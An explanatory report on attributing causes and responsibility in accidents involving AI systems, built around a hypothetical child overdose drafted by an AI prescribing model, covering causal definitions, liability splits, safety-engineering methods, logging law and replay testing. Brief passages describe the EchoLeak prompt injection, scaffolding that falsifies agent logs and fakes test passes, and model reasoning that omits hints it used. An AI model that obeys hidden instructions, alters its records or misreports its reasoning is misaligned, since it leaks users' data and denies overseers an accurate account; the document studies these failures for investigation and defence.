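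When agents act in sequence, changing an early action can change what a later agent knows. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) study agents that act over several steps, each seeing only part of the situation. Their method takes a record of one run, treats every action in it as a possible cause, and assigns each agent a degree of responsibility.

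Triantafyllou and colleagues tried several definitions of causation on a card game. At the second step, one player held the cards 1, 2 and 3, but in the contingency that made this player's move part of the cause, the player would have held 2, 3 and 4. The Halpern–Pearl definition still counts the move as part of the cause, which violates a condition they set for a good definition. Their condition seems right, because a move made with a different hand is a different decision. Responsibility also shifted from one player to the other depending on which approach they used.

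The hospital example has the same problem. If the model had drafted 120 milligrams, P ("the pharmacist approves") would still be 1, but the pharmacist would have approved a different draft. An investigator who holds P fixed while changing the draft should check that the pharmacist would have approved the new one.

### When a human backs up an AI

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) design their scheme for systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. They object to Shapley shares because these can assign more of the blame to an agent that does more of the work.

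They first score the decision to use such a system at all. They multiply the increase in the probability of a wrong decision, compared with leaving everything to humans, by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for any saving in cost. In one of their case studies, they score the decision to have the language model GPT-4 replace one of the two people who mark school essays.

For a particular bad outcome, they replace the formula with rules:

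| Would a human-only system have failed too? | Did the AI ask for help? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The human who decided |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the way it asks for help |
| No | Either | The AI and whoever designed the way it asks for help |

The rules hold the AI model and the designer responsible in the overdose because the model didn't query the weight, even if a human prescriber would have made the same mistake. Qi and colleagues admit that this may seem counterintuitive, since asking would then have changed nothing. They justify it by the standard that a responsible AI should always consider whether asking for help could prevent harm. An investigator who uses the rules should present this as a judgment about duty.

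The last row has another problem when the AI does ask for help but its suggestion misleads a doctor who would have decided correctly alone. Because a human-only system would have succeeded, the rules assign all responsibility to the AI and the designer and none to the doctor. They also leave out the pharmacist and the person who switched off the alarm.

### Dividing liability among suppliers

Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi (2026), in *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, have a narrower aim. A manufacturer pays for a failure and wants to recover the money from the suppliers of the faulty parts, under a formula that they all agreed to in their contracts. The calculation has four steps:

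1. State what each component should have produced from its inputs, what it did produce, and which states of the system count as failure.
2. Find every minimal set of components, up to a chosen size k, whose correction would have taken the system out of failure.
3. For each component X, take each set that contains it, correct the rest of the set but not X, and measure how far the system still is from safety.
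4. Average these distances for each component, and scale the results so that they add up to 1.

As a formula:

liability of X = ω × average over K of depth(K corrected)

K is the rest of a set that contains X, depth is the distance from safety, and ω does the scaling.

One example is an automatic braking system that applies a force of 420 when the limit is 250. Correcting any one part is not enough, but correcting any two of the first three is.

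| Part | Should have given | Gave | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedometer | 10 | 20 | 35% |
| Radar | 10 | 20 | 35% |
| Braking coefficient | 10 | 18 | 30% |
| Braking controller | The correct force for its inputs | 10 too much | 0% |

We calculate the speedometer's figure by averaging two cases. Correcting only the radar leaves the force 130 over the limit, and correcting only the coefficient leaves it 170 over, so the average is 150. The radar's average is also 150 and the coefficient's is 130. Dividing each average by their total of 430 gives the percentages. The controller was faulty and made the force slightly worse, but it is assigned no responsibility because correcting it never turns a failure into a safe outcome.

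Aryan and colleagues compared their results with Shapley shares on randomly generated systems of 5 to 14 components. The two usually matched exactly. They call a difference large if the gaps between the two sets of shares add up to more than 0.4, out of a possible 2. Large differences occurred in at most 7.3% of systems of any given size with k set to 3, and in up to 18.3% with k set to 2. Their method is also much faster for large systems, because its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of components.

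The method suits radars and speedometers, which come with specifications. There may be no agreed specification for what an AI model that drafts prescriptions, or a busy pharmacist, should do when a two-year-old's weight is given as 120 kilograms. If the vendor's contract doesn't require the model to query such a weight, V is not a fault and its liability is 0.

### Splitting one part into two

Each of these divisions depends on what counts as one contributor, which can change even when the incident doesn't. For example, the vendor could describe its AI as two components, a reader that passes on the recorded weight and a calculator that writes the dose.

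Describing the AI as two components, a reader and a calculator, can raise or lower its total share of responsibility. In the original overdose, either component could have queried the weight, so both had to fail. That makes five factors, each with a Shapley share of 1/5. The AI's total rises from 1/4 to 2/5, and the vendor pays more. In the two-dose case, the AI's order needs both components, so Y = (reader and calculator) or C. The clinician's share rises to 2/3 and the two components get 1/6 each. The AI's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the vendor pays less.

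Degrees of responsibility are more stable here, staying at 1 in the original overdose and 1/2 in the two-dose case. But they depend on which values a variable can take. In an example from Halpern, one voter controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both back the winner. If each must cast all their votes together, the second voter has degree 0. If they can split their votes, the second voter has degree 1/2, since the first might have split 4–4. The second voter would still have degree 1/2 even if they had one vote and the first voter had 1,000. Halpern considers weighting the variables, which requires somebody to choose the weights, or counting how many changes make the second voter decisive. Three of the first voter's eight possible changes make the second voter decisive, which gives 3/8.

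Treating everything one party controls as a single contributor stops a vendor from gaining by redrawing its own diagram, but it also makes Shapley shares depend on who employs whom. If the hospital employs the clinician, the pharmacist and whoever switched off the alarm, the hospital and the vendor become the only two contributors. Each then gets 1/2, which doubles the vendor's share. Parties who want to use Shapley shares should agree on the list of contributors before an incident, when none of them knows which list will favour them.

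### Causal weight and guilt

Halpern describes a fire that starts when Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law counts Anne's spill as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he acted maliciously. The equations are the same in both cases. Because the fire needed both the petrol and the cigarette, Anne and Bob each have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2. To tell the cases apart, Halpern has to add a ranking of what is normal.

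Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and that moral judgment needs both. Blameworthiness scores add alternatives and beliefs but leave out whether the agent actually caused the harm. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) treats causing a harm and knowing enough about it as separate conditions for moral responsibility, and points out that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score is in effect a version of the second. A pharmacist who skips the check on a safe draft therefore gets the same score as the one whose patient received the overdose, provided they believed the same things.

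If Porter and colleagues are right that an AI system can be neither liable nor blameworthy, V's quarter share in the original overdose has to go to a person or an organisation. That might be the vendor that trained the model, or the hospital, if it instructed the model in the system prompt not to ask clinicians questions. The Shapley calculation does not show which, because it gives V a quarter in both cases.

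## Is it a mistake to look for the component that caused an accident?

Giving the AI model a quarter of the responsibility for the overdose assumes that an accident can be divided into the contributions of separate parts. Some safety engineers reject that assumption. They argue that investigators who look for the component at fault miss the most important causes and discourage the people who know about them from speaking up.

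### Accidents in which nothing broke

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is a leading critic of component-level attribution. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she analyses the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after replacing the catalyst in its reactors. They warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, a protection system closed the outlet to the flare (the stack that burns off waste gas) to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The operators kept heating, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

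Every safety device had worked as designed. The operators had turned up the heat when it was already too high and had not responded to alarms, so an investigator looking for a culprit could have blamed them and looked no further. But the control system was set up for normal running and gave them almost no help with a restart. It didn't show how fast the temperature was rising, and they thought alarms were normal at that stage. They and the plant's designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them.

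Leveson distinguishes three levels of cause: the events, the conditions that led to them, and the systemic factors that allowed those conditions. The events are usually specific to one accident, while a systemic factor, such as poor control over changes to a plant, can contribute to many.

Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. A system has to stay within constraints, such as a maximum pressure, and a loss occurs when interactions among its parts violate one. Each controller, which may be a person, a program or a manager, acts on a model of the current state of whatever it controls, and updates that model from feedback. If the feedback is wrong or missing, a controller can do harm while working as designed.

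In the overdose case, the constraint is that no child receives more than the safe dose. The AI model multiplied the recorded weight correctly but had no feedback about the child's real weight. The pharmacist may have believed that the alarm was on. An analyst using CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), the accident-investigation method built on STAMP, would map who controls what, from the pharmacy software up to the hospital's managers and regulators, and ask why each controller's actions made sense at the time. The analyst would also ask how someone could switch off the alarm without the pharmacist finding out.

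Leveson's case is stronger for software, because a program can meet its specification and still be unsafe. According to Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the previous 20 years resulted from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. For example, the requirements for the Mars Polar Lander did not state that the sensors in its landing legs could give false signals, or that the software should ignore the sensors until the craft was near the ground.

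### How blame stops learning

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn of "root cause seduction", in which the belief that an accident has one root cause gives investigators an illusion of control. They fix that cause but not the process behind it, and the same accident happens again. The psychologist James Reason (1997) gives "blame and train" and "write another procedure" as familiar responses of this kind. These responses may not make the next accident less likely, but they relieve anxiety because the organisation is seen to do something.

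Blame can also keep an organisation from learning about problems. In a just culture, people can report mistakes without fear of blame, though the organisation may still discipline recklessness. Suppose another pharmacist at the hospital has also been approving drafts unread because the queue is too long. If the hospital punishes the colleague who approved the child's draft, this pharmacist will probably keep quiet, and the hospital won't learn that its pharmacists are skipping the check. Ryan and colleagues describe a just culture as the basis of good safety practice, but they don't measure how much it increases reporting.

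They also warn that an operator can become a "liability sink", which is much the same as Elish's moral crumple zone. The AI model's vendor fears blame and may hold the only complete logs. Ezell and colleagues note that developers already have little incentive to share some of their findings.

### Causes without a root cause

We can reject the idea of a root cause and still use the but-for test. According to *The Field Guide* (2017), by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, accidents have no root or primary cause, only multiple factors that are "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". The overdose fits this description, since W, V, P and L all pass the but-for test.

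Why-Because Analysis, which the computer scientist Peter Ladkin developed at Bielefeld University, turns this idea into a method. Ladkin's chapter *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* sets out the steps:

1. List the facts that may have been causes.
2. Identify the accident itself, meaning the events that directly did the harm.
3. Find its immediate causes, using the counterfactual test on each.
4. Draw the accident and its immediate causes as boxes joined by arrows.
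5. Add the other facts, using the same test on each new arrow.
6. Refine the list and the diagram.
7. Throughout, record what you did and why.

The counterfactual test is the but-for test applied to one causal link at a time. A suspected cause passes if the effect could not have occurred without it, and is then called a "necessary causal factor" of that effect.

Another check, which Sanders calls the causal sufficiency test in *Why-Because Analysis*, can reveal missing causes. The analyst asks whether the effect must occur once all its listed causes are present. In the equations for the overdose, the faulty draft, the unchecked approval and the disabled alarm are sufficient. On a real ward they wouldn't be, because somebody also has to give the child the drug, so that step needs to be added to the list.

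*Why-Because Analysis of the Glenbrook, NSW Rail Accident* (Ladkin, 2005) applies the method to a fatal collision near Sydney in 1999. After a power fault, two successive signals showed "halt". The Indian Pacific, a long-distance train, waited at the first signal for about seven minutes while its driver obtained permission by trackside telephone to pass it. The train then moved slowly for 1.1 kilometres to the second signal and stopped. The signaller then let a commuter train pass the first signal, believing the track ahead was clear but not knowing where the Indian Pacific was. The commuter driver accelerated to about 50 km/h, saw the other train some 100 metres ahead, and could not stop in time.

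Ladkin's first diagram has 14 boxes, including the collision. The table applies the counterfactual test to some of the links between them.

| Suspected cause | Effect | Would the effect have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|
| The telephone procedure is slow | The Indian Pacific is still on the track ahead | No: it would have left about seven minutes earlier |
| The Indian Pacific is still on the track ahead | The trains collide | No |
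| The signaller does not find out where the Indian Pacific is | The signaller believes the track is clear | No |
| The signaller believes the track is clear | The signaller lets the commuter train through | Probably not |
| The commuter driver believes the track is clear | The driver accelerates to 50 km/h | Probably not |
| The driver accelerates to 50 km/h | The train cannot stop in time | No: at 18 km/h it could have stopped |

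The 18 km/h in the last row is the highest speed that any witness considered consistent with the "extreme caution" the railway's rules required. Ladkin includes an omission only if a rule required the missing act. He therefore includes the driver's lack of caution and the signaller's failure to locate the Indian Pacific, though he has to presume that a rule required the signaller to locate it.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins had already drawn a diagram of the same accident that included cultural causes, such as pressure to run on time and a general blindness to risk. Ladkin found most of Hopkins's cultural arguments convincing and added these causes, which increased the number of boxes to 27. But he objected that Hopkins explained the signaller's mistake only by conditions that were present every day: the pressure to run on time, the signaller's unawareness of risk, and the lack of a board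 showing where the trains were. If these had been sufficient, the signaller would have been making mistakes continually. The explanation also needed an event, which was the commuter driver's call. For the same reason, a hospital can't explain one overdose by its "poor safety culture" alone.

According to Ladkin's *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs* (2005), Why-Because Analysis is supposed to be objective, meaning that different groups reach much the same conclusions. The paper compares Ladkin's diagram of the Glenbrook accident with Hopkins's on the 18 factors they had in common. The diagrams shared 20 links, 74% of Ladkin's and 83% of Hopkins's. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence of objectivity, because Ladkin took the facts and the cultural causes from Hopkins's book.

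Like any but-for test, the counterfactual test can miss causes when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it. In a 1993 crash at Warsaw, an aircraft ran off the runway, hit an embankment and burned. The impact would have damaged it even without the fire, so the test does not count the fire as a cause of the damage. Ladkin advises analysts to recognise such cases and establish causation another way. Halpern's modified definition would work, because it treats the fire and the impact together as a cause.

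The words "or could have" cause more problems when AI is involved. Suppose the AI model would draft an overdose once in a million attempts even when given the patient's correct weight. The overdose could have happened without the typing error, so under a strict reading the error was not a causal factor. Lewis's probabilistic version of the test avoids this problem.

### Frameworks for AI incidents

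Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to AI agents. They sort possible causes into three categories, which the table applies to the overdose.

| Category | What it covers | Example from the overdose |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding | Training left the model prone to accept implausible weights |
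| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information in this use | The record gave the weight as 120 kilograms |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly | The model did not connect the weight with the child's age |

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm and result from the other two kinds of factor. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an AI agent thinks like a person. To find out which factors were involved, they want investigators to have activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and details of the agent's tools.

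They illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email containing hidden instructions could make the AI assistant reveal confidential data. Public information shows that Copilot's scaffolding did not block the email or the leak. It doesn't show whether the underlying model mistook the hidden commands for the user's own, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those errors may need different fixes. The model's written reasoning might help distinguish them, though it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its output.

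The framework produces hypotheses about causes, so an investigator still needs something like the counterfactual test to find out which factors made a difference. It also has no obvious category for the pharmacist's approval or the workload that contributed to it. Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation scheme with separate levels for supervision and organisational influences, and a hospital would benefit from adding both.

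Ryan and colleagues at the University of York diagram people's roles and the tasks each person was supposed to do, then mark each task with a word such as "late", "missing" or "insufficient" to show how it went wrong. For the Tempe crash, they list cause and liability separately. They mark seven of the investigation's eight findings as causal contributions, but only the safety driver's inattention had led to a finding of liability. They record liability as "not tested" for four findings about Uber, and they regard the company's out-of-court settlement with the victim's family as a missed opportunity to test it.

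The causal column contains only "yes" or "none", so Arizona's weak oversight and the driver's inattention both get a "yes", even though the evidence that the weak oversight made a difference is much weaker. Ryan and colleagues leave a richer model of causal contributions to future work.

### Where the two approaches conflict

The Moerdijk explosion shows that looking for failures is a mistake, but looking for causes is different. The protection system worked as designed, but if it had left the outlet open, the gas could have escaped and the reactor would probably not have exploded, so closing the outlet probably passes the but-for test. The objection applies more strongly to methods such as Aryan and colleagues' division of liability, which compares each component's output with its specification and so would assign the protection system no liability.

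However, the but-for test does not identify the right repair. Leaving the outlet open would have let liquid into the flare, the hazard the protection system existed to prevent. To find a design that avoids both hazards, an engineer has to study how the parts interact, as Leveson recommends.

Much of the dispute is between people with different decisions to make. A hospital redesigning its prescribing system cares about future patients and should look for factors that could harm many of them. The child's family wants to know who is responsible for this overdose, and an explanation that blames only interactions doesn't identify who should pay compensation. A vendor could also use a purely systemic explanation to avoid responsibility, since it gives no one in particular a reason to retrain the model. Leveson's own analysis includes claims about components, such as that the Moerdijk reactors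 had too few temperature sensors to detect hot spots. An investigator can test that claim by working out whether more sensors would have detected them.

Redesigning a system and deciding who pays for an accident conflict when one investigation has to serve both purposes. A pharmacist who would speak freely to help with the redesign has reason to be careful if the same statement may be used to decide who pays. Separate inquiries help, but a published list of causes can still implicate the pharmacist, even with a preface disclaiming blame.

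Neither side has much evidence that its method finds causes more accurately. In Leveson's best comparison, a conventional hazard review at a fertiliser plant produced 436 recommended actions but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Leveson counts the comparison in favour of the STAMP-based alternative, but it tested how well teams foresee hazards, not how well they explain accidents.

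A graded list of causes, such as one that assigns degrees of responsibility, addresses the objection to naming a single root cause. It can also include managers and regulators alongside the AI model. But somebody has to decide how far back to trace the causes. Ladkin's diagram grew from 14 boxes to 27 largely because he added organisations he had previously left out, and no counterfactual test could have shown that he should include them.

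Systemic causes are also harder to test. Asking what would have happened at Glenbrook without the pressure to run on time means imagining a different railway. Ladkin faced a similar problem with the death of a passenger from carbon monoxide poisoning at Warsaw. Removing the gas from the scenario meant removing the fire, and perhaps the whole crash, so Ladkin called the test's result indeterminate and relied on the pathologist. Investigators who rank causes by the strength of the evidence will therefore tend to put the pharmacist's approval above the hospital's staffing policy, even if the policy is likely to harm more patients.

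An investigator can reduce this bias by breaking a systemic cause into links specific enough to test. For example, "the hospital had a poor safety culture" is too vague, so the investigator could instead say "the staffing policy left the pharmacist 20 seconds per draft." The hospital could then repeat its test with planted errors, giving some pharmacists 20 seconds per draft and others two minutes.

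## What has to be recorded for the cause to be recoverable?

A test with planted errors would show how often pharmacists miss an overdose when they have 20 seconds per draft. But only a record made that day can show how long the pharmacist who approved the child's draft spent on it.

The equations are a good guide to what to record, because each variable needs an entry that would establish its value. Some entries only let an investigator reconstruct what happened, while others also help to re-run part of the system with something changed, for example to see what the model drafts when the weight is 12 kilograms.

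| Factor | Question about the overdose | Entry that would settle it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Which software wrote the draft? | Exact versions of the model, system prompt and scaffolding | Re-running |
| Model | Did the model receive both the age and the weight? | The full input, as the model received it | Re-running |
| Model | Could the same input have led to a different draft? | Sampling settings, such as the temperature | Re-running |
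| Model | Did the model remark on the weight? | The full written reasoning, not a summary | Reconstruction, or re-running from partway through the output |
| Model | Did a tool supply a wrong number? | Each tool call, with its arguments and result | Re-running |
| Human | What did the pharmacist see? | The screen as displayed, with any warnings | Reconstruction |
| Human | Was there time to check? | When the pharmacist opened and approved the draft | Reconstruction |
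| Human | What did the pharmacist approve? | The patient, drug and dose, with any edits or overrides | Reconstruction |
| Environment | Was the alarm off, and who switched it off? | The alarm setting and its history of changes | Re-running |
| Environment | Could the order have gone out unapproved? | The permissions in force | Re-running |
| Environment | Did a database lookup fail or arrive late? | Network errors and delays, on synchronised clocks | Re-running |
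| Environment | Which chance events occurred? | The position of each random-number stream | Re-running |
| Outcome | What dose did the child receive? | The nurse's record, the pump's log or a blood test | Reconstruction |

An investigator needs all the entries marked "re-running" to repeat a run. Using the right input with the wrong system prompt tests a different system. In the Claude Code case, all three faults were outside the model's weights, so a log that recorded only the model's version would have missed them. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore wants the record of each run to include the tool definitions and approval rules in force as well as the model.

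The human entries allow only reconstruction because nobody can restore the pharmacist to the state they were in that morning.

An exact replay requires the random-number generator's position in its sequence as well as its seed, and the position is easy to overlook. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots at 24 points in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each snapshot five times, restarted the generator from the original seed, and continued with a fixed script in place of an AI model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The original run had already used some of the random numbers, and the snapshots didn't record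 how many. Once the snapshots included the generator's position, every copy matched the original.

### Tying an approval to its contents

In an invented example from Zhao, a firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Its AI agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail gateway has a record of the delivery. But the firm's policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, and the server that issues permissions has no record of one for this email. If the server's log is complete, this one email is enough to refute the firm's claim. If the server has lost its log for that hour, no one can determine from these records whether the email was approved, because the server may have issued a permission that is no longer on record.

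The pharmacist's approval has the same weakness if the log contains only "draft approved, 10:02". The software might have replaced the draft after the pharmacist opened it. The pharmacy system should store the patient, drug and dose with each approval, preferably in a log that the AI tool can't write to. Even then, as Zhao points out, nobody can tell from the record what the approver understood.

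### What a sealed log proves

A vendor that fears blame might edit its log after an incident. Signatures and hashes make this easier to detect. A digital signature shows that whoever holds a particular secret key signed a message. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, each row of the log includes the hash of the row before it:

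hash of row n = SHA-256(hash of row n − 1, n, contents of row n)

If someone edits or deletes a row in a log hashed with SHA-256, a standard hash function, the hashes no longer match from that point on. But whoever controls the log could rewrite it and recalculate every hash, so somebody outside needs to hold an earlier hash for comparison. Du and Chen's design combines the hashes of a batch of messages into one, called a Merkle root, which the vendor, operator, insurer and regulator all hold. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that without an outside copy, everyone still has to trust the operator.

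These methods protect entries after they are written, but the entries may have been false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's scaffolding falsify its own log as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

A log can also have gaps without anyone intending to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither it nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, its logs were incomplete in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. A gap like this could reverse the finding about the overdose. If the hospital's scaffolding had discarded a reply in which the model queried the weight, the log would make V look like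 the model's failure.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 logs and mixed the altered logs with the originals. One AI reader, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote among three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

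### A second record

Dai and colleagues had much more success with a second record that the scaffolding couldn't change. It contains all traffic between the scaffolding and the model, along with every process the agent starts and every file it changes. A program then compares the two records, treating anything missing from the scaffolding's log as an omission and anything found only in that log as an addition or an edit. On 84 runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for additions and edits flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs.

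The second record needs to cover both model traffic and processes. In another experiment, the scaffolding changed a failed software test's result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the false result appeared in the model traffic too. But the record of processes still contained the failure code in all 11 runs where the software test failed.

The tasks were coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The method also assumes that whoever runs the second record is honest. The researchers checked that assumption by retrieving the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, which matched exactly, but this check is less reassuring when the provider is also the vendor under suspicion.

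None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The hospital is better placed because every order must pass through the pharmacy software, which can keep its own copy. If the vendor's log has a draft for 120 milligrams and the pharmacy received an order for 1,200, the investigator knows to look at what happened between the two.

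Zhao proves that some claims cannot be confirmed without independent evidence. If an agent could send an unapproved order without leaving a trace in any record outside its control, the evidence could be identical whether or not it sent one. No reliable rule could then conclude from that evidence that a person approved every order. One clearly unapproved order would refute that claim, but confirming it requires evidence that would have revealed any unapproved order. A vendor therefore can't use a log written by its own agent to show that the agent sent no other orders.

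### What even a good log leaves out

People and machines influence each other outside the recorded channel. If the clinician phoned the pharmacist to say that the dose was fine, the call may have mattered more than anything on the screen. In Du and Chen's simulations, moving 31% of coordination off the recorded channel hid 0.157 of the responsibility on a 0-to-1 scale, but didn't cause their method to assign too much responsibility to anyone. If the AI tool places orders under the clinician's login, the pharmacy's record also can't show whether the clinician or the tool placed an order.

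A log entry for an action also doesn't confirm that the action took effect. The AI model's log looks the same in the two-dose case and the blocked-order case. The two cases differ in D, which only the pharmacy's dispensing record contains. Even that record doesn't show that a nurse gave the child the drug.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its output. When Anthropic's researchers planted hints in test questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the answers that used it. A complete log therefore shows what the model wrote, but not whether it is an accurate explanation. The AI readers in Dai and colleagues' study handled this distinction badly, overestimating by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words.

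The model's full reasoning is still worth keeping. Later output depends on the earlier text, so an investigator who wants to restart the model partway through needs the exact words rather than a summary.

### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the EU AI Act's main rule on logging. High-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

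The hospital would benefit from a similar list, but Article 12 has none for prescribing tools. A vendor might argue that logging the time and outcome of each draft is enough to comply, but no one could re-run the model from those logs. On the human side, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and errors is not enough when a failure comes from unclear roles or poor oversight.

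Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the party's control, so the hospital does not have to keep the model's input if only the vendor has it. Six months is also too short when a harm takes a year to discover.

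These duties have not started. Following an amendment in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The National Law Review counts medical devices among those products, so the later date would apply to the prescribing tool if it is a high-risk medical device. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that some systems already on the market have a grace period.

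Carmakers have more specific rules. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires a time-stamped entry when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Event data recorders, which the EU requires in new cars, store a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. Together these records can show whether a human or the software was driving and how the car moved. But neither record has to include what the software detected. Investigators of the Tempe crash needed that information to find that the software kept reclassifying Herzberg.

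### What technical standards add

Two draft standards should make Article 12 more specific. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 covers the technical side of logging, while the European prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. Companies that follow the European standard should eventually be legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to Zhao, both standards were still awaiting approval in September 2026.

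CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), an earlier draft of the first standard, lists events that trigger a log entry, including user requests, their outcomes, human oversight and "outlier input". The outlier trigger would probably have failed in the overdose, because software that doesn't recognise 120 kilograms as implausible for a two-year-old won't log it as an outlier. Requests and outcomes are safer triggers because the software doesn't have to detect a problem first.

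Hospitals already keep audit trails of who opened a patient's record. In the draft of ISO's *Health informatics* (2026), however, these trails link to parts of the health record instead of storing the medical data. If someone corrects a child's weight to 12 kilograms and the record keeps no old versions, the trail won't show what the clinician originally typed.

Conventions for AI agents have similar gaps. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so an agent's log could contain "place order" without the dose. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring software, has conventions for recording the model, sampling settings and tool calls, but the 2025 version makes recording the text of prompts and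 replies optional and leaves it off by default. Those defaults are enough to find a slow or failed call, but the overdose came from a call that worked normally, and nobody could re-run it without the prompt.

### Reasons to record less

Privacy is the strongest objection to recording everything. The model's full input includes the child's medical history, and a log of how long each pharmacist looks at each draft is surveillance of staff. If managers use that log to rank pharmacists, the pharmacists may stop trusting them enough to report mistakes.

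As a compromise, *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents separately from the log's hash chain and erases them after a set period. The chain covers only fingerprints of the contents and the decisions made, so investigators can still verify it afterwards. This works well for proving that a decision took place, but investigators can re-run the model on the original input only before the contents are erased.

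Storage is a weaker objection, at least for text. On the 84 runs, Dai and colleagues' second record needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, although the way they stored it took up 2.78 times as much space. Complete snapshots of a hospital's computer systems would need far more space. According to the ISO draft, logging can also slow a system down.

Vendors may not want to reveal system prompts, model weights or unsummarised reasoning to a customer or competitor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends keeping sensitive records private and publishing only their hashes. The vendor could then show the records to an independent expert, who would check them against the hashes. Deleted records can't be recovered from their hashes, so the contract should require the vendor to keep the records and should specify what happens if it doesn't.

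A hospital that can't keep everything could store full inputs, outputs and settings, encrypted, for a fixed period and allow access only for investigations. As soon as someone reports an incident, it should suspend deletion of the relevant records and ask the vendor to do the same. The vendor also needs to preserve the exact model version, because even a perfect copy of the child's prompt is of little use for a re-run without the model that processed it.

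## What can re-running an incident show, and what can it not?

Suppose the vendor has preserved the model that drafted the child's prescription, and the hospital has the full prompt, the settings and the tool results. An investigator can then run the draft again with something changed. Such a counterfactual replay has four steps:

1. Restore the recorded state just before the point in question.
2. Change one thing.
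3. Let the system run on from there.
4. Compare the outcomes with those of unchanged replays.

Suppose also that the system prompt included an instruction not to ask clinicians questions. Because the model's output is partly random, the investigator tests the instruction's effect by running 100 replays with it and 100 without it, keeping the pharmacist's approval and the alarm setting unchanged. An overdose follows in 80 of the replays with the instruction and 30 of those without it.

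The unchanged replays are needed for comparison, because 20 of them ended safely although nobody had repaired anything. An investigator who removed the instruction, ran the model once and got a safe result might just have been lucky. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how common such luck is. They took failed runs of AI agents in a simulated retailer's back office, picked steps at random and ran the agents on from there with the original action. The agents succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations. Canale and Soulis therefore compare any proposed correction with a placebo, which is the same number of continuations from the original action. In one case, the correction succeeded in none of five continuations and the placebo in three of five, so the correction had probably made things worse.

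A rerun can succeed without fixing the original fault. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. The agents failed because the pages they retrieved did not contain the observations they needed. In one fresh run, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged that they were relying on general historical patterns.

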